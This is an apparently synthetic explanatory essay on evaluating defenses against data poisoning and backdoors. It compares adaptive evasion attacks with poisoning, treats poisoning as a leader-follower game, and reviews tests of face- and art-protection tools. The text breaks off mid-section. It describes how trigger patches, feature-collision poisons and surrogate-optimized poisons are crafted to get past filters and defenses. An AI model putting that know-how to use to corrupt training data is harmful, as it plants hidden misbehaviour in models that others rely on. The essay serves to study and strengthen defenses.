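# Why adaptive attacks are harder to define for data poisoning than for test-time evasion

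## Adaptive attacks at test time, and what data poisoning is

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model errs on it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a model later trained on them misbehaves. Researchers have proposed many defenses against both kinds of attack, and they have settled on judging evasion defenses with adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defense by someone who knows exactly how that defense works. Researchers who propose poisoning defenses now often claim to have passed the same test, but it takes some reading to find out what they tested.

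*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) has an appendix on resistance to adaptive attacks. Its defense is against backdoors, a form of poisoning in which the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. During training, the defender adds a small side branch that tends to learn the backdoor before the main network does. The defender discards the branch after training.

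In Zhu and colleagues' first adaptive test, the attacker has the clean data and knows the network's architecture but takes no part in the training. The attacker trains a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim's, while adjusting the trigger on each poisoned image so that the surrogate stays unsure about that image for longer. Since the defense relies on the network learning poisoned images quickly, images that it learns slowly ought to get past the side branch. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered test images to which one trained model gives the attacker's label, was 99.99% without the defense and 0% with it.

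Zhu and colleagues explain the drop by the optimized triggers losing their effect when training starts again from new random weights. This makes the zero hard to interpret, because the 99.99% seems to come from the network on which the attacker tuned the triggers. If those triggers would have failed on any freshly trained network, defended or not, then the defense contributed little to the drop. The appendix gives no separate figure for an undefended network trained from scratch on the finished poisons. A second attack built the side branch into the surrogate and ended at 0.01%, which they explain the same way.

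Other recent papers use "adaptive" for quite different experiments. In *DEFUSE* (2026), which describes a backdoor defense for image encoders, the "adaptive attack" is a small change to the input at test time that makes a triggered image look clean to the detector, so it is an evasion attack on a poisoning defense. A separate check, called "adaptive poisoning", leaves some backdoored images in the data used to fit the defense. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026), the strongest adaptive attacker trains the victim's model and simulates the whole defense during training, which someone who only contributes data can't do. The attacker in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) knows the training data and the model but deliberately not the defense; the paper reserves "adaptive" for a stronger attacker who does know it.

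### Evasion

The evasion side has a cleaner story, and the poisoning papers borrow their vocabulary from it. Suppose training has produced a classifier $f$ with weights $\theta$. The attacker holds an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$ and may submit any $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. With $L$ a loss that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big).$$

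For images, $D$ is often the largest change to any single pixel. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the average of the maximum loss over inputs as a common definition of robustness. Attackers usually can't compute this maximum exactly, so they approximate it in steps. They work out which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, take a small step, bring the image back within the allowed distance if it has gone outside, and repeat. The weights $\theta$ are constants in the formula, so changing $x'$ doesn't change them.

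For example, a classifier might sort inputs by a single number. In its training data, class A averages 0 and class B averages 10, so it puts the boundary halfway, at 5. It correctly assigns an input at 5.5 to B. An attacker who is allowed to shift inputs by up to 0.6 can lower that input to 4.9, and the classifier then assigns it to A. The attacker only needs to know the boundary to find this attack, and nothing else about the training.

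### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defense and is restricted only by the threat model. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. In one example, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the network, and may change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255.

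Under this definition, if a defense's designers patch it after an attack succeeds, the attack no longer counts as adaptive, and someone has to design a new one against the patched version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the final measurement on test data, which a careful experimenter makes after the model is finished. They also set no limit on the attacker's computing. In their view, a defense that only lengthens the search for an adversarial example from one second to ten adds no robustness.

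They are more flexible about what the attacker knows. They list what a defender might grant or withhold: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness used at test time, and query access to the model. They argue that a compelling threat model grants at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. The defenses they attacked were all claimed to hold in the white-box setting, where the attacker also has the weights.

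There were nine of these defenses, all accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which stops the climbing procedure without removing the adversarial examples it would have found. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and one partially. One defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it and brought accuracy down only to 32.8%. They dismissed a stronger attack, over more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues climbed the loss averaged over many random draws and brought accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred ten times out of ten. They needed to know only the distribution of the classifier's random numbers, not which numbers it would draw.

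The assumption that the attacker knows the design comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist writing on military ciphers, argued that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning by assuming that the adversary knows exactly how the defense works, apart from a small secret that the defender can justify keeping. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and queries to the system should reveal nothing about it. Fresh randomness at each prediction meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

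They see no justification for testing a defense against an attacker who is unaware of it. Withstanding such an attacker is weak evidence that a defense works. But an attack result is stronger if the attack succeeds without knowledge of the defense, as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* claims its own does.

Researchers came to agree that defenses should be tested with adaptive attacks, but many did not carry out the tests well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defenses evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from leading conferences, although almost all of the teams that proposed those defenses had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

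The new attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used existing techniques. Often the original authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how their own defense would affect it. Others had maximized a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimizer could have reached a high loss while the image was still classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated for the defenses of the time, since no single strategy would have sufficed for all thirteen defenses they studied. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in twelve defenses for language models, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero.

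### Why the test is workable for evasion

All of this leans on the situation of a white-box evasion attacker, which is unusually comfortable. Four facts about it matter:

- The model is fixed before the attack. Training is over, and the weights that the attacker studies are the weights that will classify the altered input.
- The attacker can compute the model's output on any candidate input, and usually the gradient too. If the model randomizes its predictions, the attacker can sample them.
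- The attacker can check success before acting, by running the altered input through a private copy of the model.
- A failed attempt costs only computing time, so the attacker can try again from another starting point or with another loss.

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to double the number of steps and see whether the attack improves, to restart the search from random positions (at least ten restarts worked well in earlier studies), and to confirm that a large enough distortion always succeeds. An attacker with no limit on distortion can replace the picture with one of another class, so if an unlimited attack fails, the attack is faulty. All these checks require a finished model that the evaluator can run repeatedly.

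The rule for reporting results also assumes that the attacker can check whether an attack works before using it. Suppose an evaluator tries two attacks on four images that the model classifies correctly. The first fools the model on images 1 and 2, and the second on images 2 and 3. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy. But an attacker who can check results beforehand would choose an attack for each image, using the first on image 1, either one on image 2, and the second on image 3. The model would then classify only image 4 correctly, for an accuracy of 25%.

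Athalye and colleagues recommended this way of counting in 2018, and the 2019 guidelines put it on their checklist. Write $c(a(x)) = 1$ if the model still classifies input $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. The figure to report is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a}\; c\big(a(x)\big) \qquad\text{and not}\qquad \min_{a}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; c\big(a(x)\big).$$

The left side can never exceed the right, because choosing an attack for each image is at least as good for the attacker as choosing one for the whole set. Carlini and colleagues concede that the two are often close in practice. They still prefer the per-image figure, partly because it prevents claims that defense A is better against attack X while defense B is better against attack Y. It gives each defense a single number, its accuracy when each image is attacked with whichever attack works best on it.

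### Data poisoning as a two-level problem

A poisoner does not directly change the trained model's weights or, in most forms of the attack, the test inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, sorts the attacks into three kinds by what the attacker wants from the trained model.

Availability poisoning (called "indiscriminate" in the survey) aims to degrade the model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning aims to change the model's output on particular test inputs without affecting the rest. For example, a road-sign classifier might read one specific stop sign as a speed limit but still read other signs correctly. Backdoor poisoning targets any input that carries a trigger, so a sticker on any stop sign could make the classifier read it as a speed limit. A backdoor attacker therefore poisons the training data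 and later applies the trigger at test time, which is how a test-time change to the input could be taken for an adaptive attack in *DEFUSE*.

In the plainest backdoor attacks nobody optimizes anything. The attacker pastes a small patch onto some randomly chosen training images, relabels them and hopes. More ambitious attackers search for the poisons that work best, and then their problem has two levels. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean training data and $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ the poisons, where $\delta$ stands for everything the attacker chooses about them within a permitted set $\Delta$. In a slightly condensed version of the survey's notation, the attacker solves

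$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; A\big(\theta^{\star}\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\, \theta\big).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training: the defender fits the weights to clean data plus poisons, treating all of it as clean. The left-hand part is the attacker's objective, a loss $A$ that falls as the trained model gets closer to what the attacker wants. The three kinds of poisoning differ only in $A$. Below, $V$ is a set of clean validation examples, and $T$ is a set of target inputs with the labels the attacker wants for them.

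| Kind of poisoning | What the attacker wants | $A(\theta^{\star})$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | High error on ordinary inputs | $-L(V, \theta^{\star})$ |
| Targeted | Chosen inputs misread, everything else normal | $L(V, \theta^{\star}) + L(T, \theta^{\star})$ |
| Backdoor | Inputs with the trigger misread, everything else normal | $L(V, \theta^{\star}) + L(T \text{ with trigger}, \theta^{\star})$ |

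The one-number classifier from earlier shows how this differs from evasion. Its boundary stood at 5, halfway between the average of class A (0) and the average of class B (10), and it correctly put an input at 5.5 in class B. This time the attacker can't alter that input but can add one training example with the label A. Suppose class A has nine clean examples. A poison at value $p$ moves the average of A to $p/10$ and the boundary to

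$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{p}{10} + 10\right) = 5 + \tfrac{p}{20}.$$

Any $p$ above 10 moves the boundary past 5.5. With $p = 12$, the boundary moves to 5.6 and the model misclassifies an unmodified input, which makes this a simple example of targeted poisoning. The evasion attacker needed to know only the boundary, while the poisoner needed to know the averages, the number of examples in class A and the rule by which training turns data into a boundary. The poisoner needed the rule because the poison affects the model's answer only through it.

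For real models the same dependence appears in the gradient. To improve a poison, the attacker has to know how the trained weights would shift if the poison changed a little:

$$\frac{dA}{d\delta} = \left(\frac{d\theta^{\star}}{d\delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta} A(\theta^{\star}).$$

The second factor is an ordinary gradient, computed at a known set of weights. The first factor is how the result of the whole training process changes with its data. Cinà and colleagues trace the use of this factor in poisoning to work on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. There it can be derived by implicit differentiation, which means differentiating the condition that training has reached its minimum. For deep networks, attackers approximate it. Some run part of the training with the poisons in place and differentiate back through the steps. Others craft poisons that move the weights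 during training in the direction they want.

In one case poisoning looks almost like evasion. A defender may download a finished feature extractor $\phi$, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and train only a small classifier on top of it. An attacker who has the same $\phi$ can take an image $x$ from the class they want the model to answer, and alter it slightly until its features match those of the target $z$:

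$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \big\|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(z)\big\|_2^2 .$$

There is no inner training problem here, because $\phi$ existed before the attack and doesn't change. The poison is also correctly labeled, so a human checking the data would accept it. Cinà and colleagues note that these attacks weaken when the attacker doesn't know the exact extractor, and may fail altogether when the defender trains the whole network from scratch.

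Training from scratch on collected data is also the setting where the four facts stop holding, each at a different point in the attack. No trained weights exist yet when the attacker chooses the poisons, so the model is not fixed before the attack. The survey defines a white-box poisoner as one with complete knowledge of the system, including access to the trained parameters, but in this setting no one could literally grant that access when the poisons are made.

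To score a candidate poison, the attacker needs the output of $\theta^{\star}$. They can instead train a surrogate and use its output, which is what most poisoners without full knowledge of the victim do, according to Cinà and colleagues. Before releasing the poisons, the attacker can check their success only on surrogates. Once the defender has trained on the data, the attacker can't try again on that model, whether or not they learn the result. A second attempt requires another chance to insert examples into the data and another round of training.

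## The poisoner moves first

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after seeing the defense. This order matches evasion in practice, where the model is trained before anyone attacks it. A poisoner, however, releases the poisoned data before the defender trains on it. So it isn't obvious whether a fair test should let the poisoner study the defense or let the defender study the poison.

The order in which the two sides decide can differ from the order in which their decisions take effect. Suppose a company settles in January how it will filter its data and train, an attacker posts poisoned images in March, and the company collects them and trains in June. The attacker could have designed the images for the January procedure. If the company instead collects the images first and settles on a procedure only in May, after looking at them, the attacker had nothing definite to design for, and the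 company can pick whatever works best on the data it has. The poisoner acts before training in both cases, but the attacker's chances depend on who commits first.

### One poison for each defense, or one poison for all

Let $S(p,d)$ be the attack success rate of poison $p$ when the defender uses pipeline $d$, averaged over the random choices of training. The pipeline is everything the defender does from receiving the data to deploying the model. Two claims about $S$ sound alike:

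$$\forall d\;\, \exists p:\; S(p,d) \ge 0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists p\;\, \forall d:\; S(p,d) \ge 0.8.$$

The left-hand claim is that every defense can be beaten by some poison, which may differ from one defense to the next. The right-hand claim is that a single poison beats every defense the trainer might choose later. The right-hand claim implies the left-hand one, but not the reverse.

Research on broken defenses mostly shows that an attacker who knows a particular defense can beat it. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) repeats a general reason to expect this of filters: an attacker can search for poisons that score as normal on whatever measure of oddness the defender uses to throw out suspicious examples. To do this, the attacker must know which measure the defender uses.

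A small example shows how much the two claims can differ. The attacker has two poisons, the defender has two defenses, and the entries are success rates.

| | Defense 1 | Defense 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Poison B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The attacker's success rate depends on who sees the other's choice first, even though the poisons and defenses are the same. An attacker who sees the defense first answers defense 1 with poison A and defense 2 with poison B. The defender's best choice is then defense 2, which still fails 80% of the time. A defender who sees the poison first answers poison A with defense 2 and poison B with defense 1. The attacker's best choice is then poison B, which succeeds only 20% of the time.

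The gap can shrink to nothing in other examples, but it can never go the other way:

$$\max_p \min_d S(p,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_p S(p,d).$$

To see why, take any poison $p$ and any defense $d$. $p$'s worst result against any defense is at most $S(p,d)$, which is at most the best result of any poison against $d$. This holds for every pair, including the attacker's best $p$ and the defender's best $d$.

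In a middle case, both sides choose in secret and may randomize. If the attacker uses poison A with probability 3/7, the attack succeeds half the time against either defense. If the defender chooses between the defenses with a fair coin, either poison succeeds half the time. Neither side can guarantee a better result, so the value of the game is 0.5. The defender can announce in advance that they will toss a coin, as long as they toss it after the attacker has released the poison and the attacker can't predict the result. Secret training seeds work on a similar principle.

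To hold the attacker to 0.2, the defender has to find out which poison is in the data and have the matching defense ready, rather than choose a defense by coin flip.

### Poisoning as a game with a leader and a follower

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. When the attacker leads, this is the two-level problem for availability poisoning. The attacker picks poisons $x$ to maximize a loss $\ell$ on clean validation data, knowing that the defender will then pick the weights $\theta$ that minimize a training loss $f$ on clean data plus poisons. When $f$ and $\ell$ are the same function, the game is zero-sum and the problem becomes $\max_x \min_\theta \ell(x,\theta)$, which has the form of the left side of the inequality. They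 add that the defender could lead instead, and that both orders are realistic, depending on how aware the defender is of poisoning.

They tried both orders on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with poisons amounting to 3% of the training set. When the attacker moved first, accuracy fell by 2.79 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.50 for a small neural network and 1.11 for a convolutional network. When the defender moved first, it fell by 2.56, 1.06 and 0.47. So the attacker did better by moving first, which seems to contradict the inequality.

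The inequality assumes a defender who picks $d$ to make the attack fail, so it doesn't apply to Lu and colleagues' follower, which only fits the training data, poisons included. In the two-by-two example, suppose the trainer always uses defense 1 because it gives the lower training loss. An attacker who knows this can commit first to poison A and succeed 0.9 of the time, compared with 0.8 if they moved second against a defender who had chosen with poisoning in mind. Going first puts the attacker at little disadvantage when the response is predictable and isn't chosen to counter the attack.

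The zero-sum version of the game described poisoning badly. Poisons that maximized the shared loss lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.02 points and slightly raised the accuracy of both neural networks. The shared loss includes the loss on the poisons, so an attacker can raise it without changing the model's answers on clean test data much.

Lu and colleagues also tested their poisons against defenses they had not designed them for. One was Sever, a filter that here removes the 3% of training examples with the most unusual gradients. It cut the accuracy loss from 2.79 to 2.13 points for logistic regression and from 1.11 to 0.98 for the convolutional network. They call Sever a potentially good defense and suggest that an attacker might need to design a poison specially to get past it. Their experiment tests a poison against a defense that the trainer picks afterwards, so it doesn't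 show how Sever would do against a poison designed for it.

### Facial recognition and photos that nobody can take back

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-developed argument that moving first hurts the poisoner. It studies Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people use to alter their photos slightly before posting them. The alterations are meant to ensure that if a company scrapes the photos and builds a facial recognition system from them, the system will fail to recognize the person in new, unaltered pictures. The paper follows the vocabulary of poisoning and calls the user the attacker and the company the defender, even though the user is protecting her privacy and the company is trying to breach it.

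They describe the usual test of such tools as a static game. The user perturbs her photos and hands them over once, the trainer builds a model from them, and a tester shows the model an unperturbed photo. The user wins if the model misclassifies that photo and the perturbed photos still look close to the originals.

Their dynamic game has many rounds. In each one the user hands over new photos and either side may change its method, but the trainer keeps everything from earlier rounds. Suppose that in round 7 the trainer finds a method that resists the poisons of rounds 1 to 4. The trainer can then use only the photos from those rounds, so a better poison in round 8 doesn't help the user.

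The argument against the tools has five premises:

1. The user has to perturb her photos before posting them, and once a company has scraped a copy she can't change it.
2. The trainer chooses a training method after collecting the photos, and can choose again later.
3. Faces change slowly, so old photos stay useful. A model that learned a face from photos taken at age 20 can reliably recognize it at 30.
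4. The tools are public, so the trainer can run them on other photos and study the result, while the user can't see the trainer's model.
5. Recognition models keep improving, and perturbations that someone designed for old models tend not to work on new ones.

The first three premises establish only that the trainer moves second for as long as the photos remain useful. Moving second doesn't help if every available response loses. Premise 4 adds that the trainer can win by adapting, and premise 5 that the trainer can win by waiting. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that a poison would have to fool all future models. They also conclude that no arms race can develop, because better poisons can't protect the photos that companies already hold.

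Premises 4 and 5 are empirical and were tested experimentally. The experiments used over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. Each run treated one celebrity as the user and perturbed all of that person's training photos, and the results are averages over 20 such users. The recognition system used a feature extractor to turn each photo into a list of numbers, then gave each new photo the name on the training photo with the closest numbers. With a standard extractor called WebFace, the system misidentified users of the tools 55 to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

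To adapt, the trainer took the photos of half the celebrities, ran the tools on them, and fine-tuned the extractor to give original and perturbed photos the same name. Afterward, the error for users of the tools was no higher than for the average user. This is easier than making a model robust to evasion, because the perturbations here are fixed, while an evasion attacker can compute a new perturbation for the new model.

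Detection was also easy. A network trained on photos of 25 people to tell perturbed photos from clean ones reached 99.8% precision and recall on photos of 20 other people. Performance did depend on which tool had perturbed the training photos. A detector trained on Fawkes also worked on LowKey, with 99.4% accuracy, but one trained on LowKey caught only 43.9% of photos perturbed by Fawkes in its strongest mode.

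Waiting gave more mixed results. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error only on WebFace, the extractor its developers had used to design the perturbations. Version 1.0, from April 2021, worked on several older extractors and caused 100% error on the one it targeted, but failed on MagFace, which had come out a month before. LowKey worked on MagFace but caused only 16% error on a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had tuned for faces. That was still about twice the model's error on clean photos, and nobody was known to be running such a system.

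They also tested how long ordinary test-time perturbations stay effective. A network from December 2015 had 8% accuracy on images altered to fool four networks from around 2015, compared with 76% on the unaltered images. A network from October 2020 had 57% accuracy on the same altered images, compared with 83% on the unaltered ones. The perturbations therefore became less effective gradually, but still reduced accuracy after five years.

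The clearest test of how earlier photos commit a user combined both versions of Fawkes. The newer version, 1.0, had caused 100% error on its target extractor when used alone. When half of a user's photos were protected with the older version and half with the newer one, the error was 6%. A nearest-neighbor system needs only one earlier photo of the user that it can read properly, and the older version's weaker protection left enough of them. Someone who had used the older version therefore could not regain her privacy by updating.

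Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge one way around premise 4: if each user's tool added its own secret randomness, a trainer who learned from one user's perturbations might not be able to handle another's. They call designing such an attack an open problem, and add that a trainer could still defeat it by waiting for later models. They also note that someone could build a new poison that fools CLIP and every other model they tried. So they accept that some poison beats each current model, but deny that any poison will beat later models.

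### Tests on newer image-protection tools

Artists now use similar tools against image generators. A forger can fine-tune a generator on a few of an artist's pictures to produce new ones in that style, and tools such as Glaze and Mist perturb the pictures to spoil the fine-tuning. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on ten artists. Human judges compared forgeries made from protected art with forgeries made from unprotected art. If the judges preferred the forgeries made from protected art half the time, the protection had no effect.

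The most effective method added random noise to the protected pictures and ran them through an ordinary upscaling program. Judges then preferred the forgery more than 40% of the time for the median artist, for each of the three tools. Against Glaze, a forger who used a different fine-tuning script but did not try to get around the protection reached 30%. Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%.

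These forgers didn't need to wait, because their methods relied on techniques that existed before the tools did. The result therefore supports the premise about adapting but is not evidence about waiting. Glaze's developers responded with a version aimed at these methods, but it doesn't protect pictures already online. Hönig and colleagues also let the forger try four methods and keep the best result for each picture, and this beat the comparison pictures for all three tools. They point out that part of the advantage comes from having four attempts against one, but a real forger can also make four attempts and look at the results, while the artist gets only one attempt.

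Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, removed protections using general image models and prompts such as "Denoise this image". This worked on six protection schemes across eight case studies, though several of the schemes are watermarks or guards against editing rather than poisoning. More capable models worked better, which fits the premise about waiting. In two cases, they also built the denoising model into the process that computes the perturbation, so the protector knew the response in advance. The denoiser still removed the perturbation, so in those two cases, at least, moving first can't be the whole explanation.

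*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies the same situation for image editing. The owner commits to a protection designed with the help of a surrogate model, and the other side then cleans the image and edits it with a different model. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that researchers still test most of them against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all. They report that claims of protection fail most often against informed opponents.

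*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports tests of photos with protective perturbations on a more realistic recognition system, which finds, aligns and crops the face. The perturbations work at test time, so this is evasion, but the photos likewise can't be changed after release. One standard method lost 56% of its measured protection, and 90 to 98% on three newer recognizers not used in its design. But when Parlayıcı and colleagues accounted for alignment in computing the perturbations, protection on those recognizers and on a commercial system rose by 24 to 58 percentage points. A protector who commits first can prepare for a range of systems if she can guess what they have in common. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not retrain a recognizer to resist the new perturbations, so the study doesn't test the premise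 about adapting.

### Hidden attacks leave the trainer nothing to respond to

The trainer in the facial-recognition study knows what to respond to, because the tools are public and anyone with a few unaltered photos of the users can see the system fail. Availability poisoning is similar, since the trainer can measure the lost accuracy and change the training until accuracy recovers. Geiping and colleagues point out that targeted and backdoor poisoning offer no such signal. The model works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, so the defender has no real way to notice the attack and can't adapt to it.

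In one of their backdoor tests, the attacker put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The undefended network gave the attacker's label to about 70% of triggered images and still classified about 92% of ordinary images correctly. A targeted attack is even harder to detect from test accuracy, because if its single target were among 10,000 test images, the mistake would lower accuracy by 0.01 of a percentage point.

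For comparison, Lu and colleagues' attack on a larger CIFAR-10 network lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%. Even that drop is noticeable only to a trainer who knows what accuracy to expect. Someone who had never had a clean copy of the data could assume that accuracy was only 89% because the task was difficult.

Waiting doesn't require noticing anything, so this objection doesn't refute premise 5. But a later defense matters less when the poisoner wants to cause a mistake than when they want to prevent recognition. Suppose a company trains with defense 1 this year and defense 2 next year, on data containing poison A, which succeeds with probability 0.9 against defense 1 and 0.1 against defense 2. If the two trainings are independent, a user who needs the poison to work both times has a chance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. An attacker who needs it to work only once has a chance of $1 - 0.1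 \times 0.9 = 0.91$. If the attacker wants one fraudulent document to pass this year, next year's better model can't prevent that.

It is also less clear that backdoors become less effective as models improve. Fawkes fails on a better model because that model can recognize the face despite the perturbation. But a backdoor trigger predicts the attacker's label in the poisoned data, so there is no obvious reason why a model that learns patterns better would fail to learn that association.

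### A published pipeline is a first move

The facial-recognition argument also depends on whose method is public. In that case, the poisoners' method was public and the trainer's was secret. This reverses when a company releases its training code and keeps using it, or when a researcher proposes a defense for others to adopt. The defender has then committed to a method first, even though training happens after the poisoning.

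Geiping and colleagues test their own defense on these terms. During training, the defender repeatedly picks some training images as stand-in targets, crafts poisons against them, and trains the network to classify the stand-ins correctly anyway. The attacker knows the architecture, the defense and settings such as the learning rate, but not the initial weights or the order of the batches. The best attack Geiping and colleagues found was to train a surrogate model with exactly the same defense and settings, then craft the poisons on it.

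Poisons made with an ordinary surrogate did very badly against the defended training, but Geiping and colleagues say they would also do badly after most other changes to the training procedure, including a different learning rate. The attacker should therefore prepare for the defended training, because if a poison fails because it was prepared for different training, its failure is poor evidence for the defense.

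With attacks adapted where possible, success rates against networks trained from scratch fell from 90% to 0% for one method and from 69.5% to 10% for another. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show that the attack never works.

### Which order suits which claim

A claim that a particular defense resists poisoning is about one $d$. The right test holds that pipeline fixed and lets the attacker design a poison for it, so the figure to report is $\max_p S(p,d)$, which is 0.9 for defense 1 in the example and 0.8 for defense 2. The attacker still has to release the poison before training and doesn't get the trained weights. The defender can't excuse a bad result by saying that a real trainer would have switched to something else, because the claim was about this defense.

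The order is reversed for a claim that a poison works whatever the trainer does, including a claim that a tool will protect photos. The tester holds the poison fixed and lets trainers respond with anything they can find, so the figure is $\min_d S(p,d)$, which is 0.1 for poison A and 0.2 for poison B. That minimum should include future models, which nobody can run yet. A tester can at least try old poisons on models that appeared later, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did.

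Neither kind of test settles whether any poison could protect photos or whether any defense could stop poisoning. Breaking Fawkes, LowKey, Glaze and Mist shows only that those particular poisons fail. The claim that all such tools will fail depends on the premises that model trainers can adapt to a poison after its release and can wait for better methods.

The remaining defenders say they will respond to whatever they find in the data. If they can write that response down as a rule, the rule is itself a pipeline that an attacker can study. The same is true of settings the defender tunes on the poisoned data. In the example, the rule might be to run a detector that guesses which poison is present and then use the matching defense. If the detector is always right, the attacker succeeds with probability at most 0.2, even with full knowledge of the rule. If it is right 90% of the time, poison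 B succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$. If it is right half the time, that probability rises to 0.5, the same as with the coin.

An attacker who knows the rule will also try to fool the detector. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider a trainer who runs an accurate model first and switches to a more robust one when no old photo is a close match. Users could work together, each perturbing her photos to match someone else's face, so that the accurate model finds a close but wrong match. The trainer could then add a check for perturbed photos, which the users would also have to fool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect the trainer to win, because the users have to commit to their photos before the trainer decides on the check. If the trainer had published the check first and kept to it, the users could have designed their photos to pass it.

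## Training randomness

A trainer who publishes a pipeline and follows it can still withhold the random numbers used in training by not drawing them until the run starts, when the poison is already in the data. Two runs of the same pipeline on the same poisoned data then produce different models, and the attack may succeed on one and fail on the other.

### One poisoned dataset, many models

A network trained from scratch starts from random weights. The trainer reshuffles the examples for every pass through the data, called an epoch, and feeds them to the network in small batches. Most image pipelines also flip or crop the pictures at random, and some defenses add random noise. The training seed is the set of all these random choices in one run.

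Shuffling the training data is enough on its own to affect an attack. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) trained networks in batches of 128 and often poisoned 1% of the images in *Witches' Brew*, an attack that predates the defense described earlier. At that rate a batch holds 1.28 poisons on average, and about 28% of batches hold none. The attacker can't predict which poisons will share a batch or what the weights will be at that point. A random crop can also remove part of a perturbation.

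For a fixed pipeline, write $s(p,r)=1$ if poison $p$ succeeds with seed $r$, and $s(p,r)=0$ if it fails. Here $p$ stands for everything the attacker puts into the data. The success of the poison is a probability over seeds:

$$S(p) = \Pr_r\big[s(p,r)=1\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[s(p,r)\big].$$

A single training run shows only whether the poison succeeded in that run. If a poison's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 18 percentage points with eight runs and about 3 with 300.

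*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) slightly alters training photos, of dogs for instance, so that a network trained from scratch will classify one particular bird as a dog. For one bird, the researchers made 500 poisoned dog photos, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and trained 300 networks on the poisoned data. About half of the networks called the bird a dog. The researchers then made five more sets of poisons from other random starting points, and the results were almost the same for all six. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the randomness in the victim's training and hardly at all on the attacker's starting point.

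The seed matters most when the attack is moderately strong. In another test, Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks at each of three levels of poisoning. Without poisoning, every network classified the target bird correctly. With 5% of the data poisoned, nearly every network misclassified it. At 0.5%, only some did. Accuracy on other images looked the same at all three levels.

Results also varied between training runs in a commercial system. Geiping and colleagues uploaded one poisoned copy of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, to Google's automatic training service and trained a model on it five times. The attacker's label was the model's first choice for the target in one of the five runs and among its top five choices in all of them.

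### What the seed is worth to an attacker

An attacker who knew the seed, the clean data and the rest of the pipeline could run the victim's training in advance. They could try one poison after another and keep one that works for that seed. An attacker without the seed has to choose one poison for all seeds. The first attacker can never do worse:

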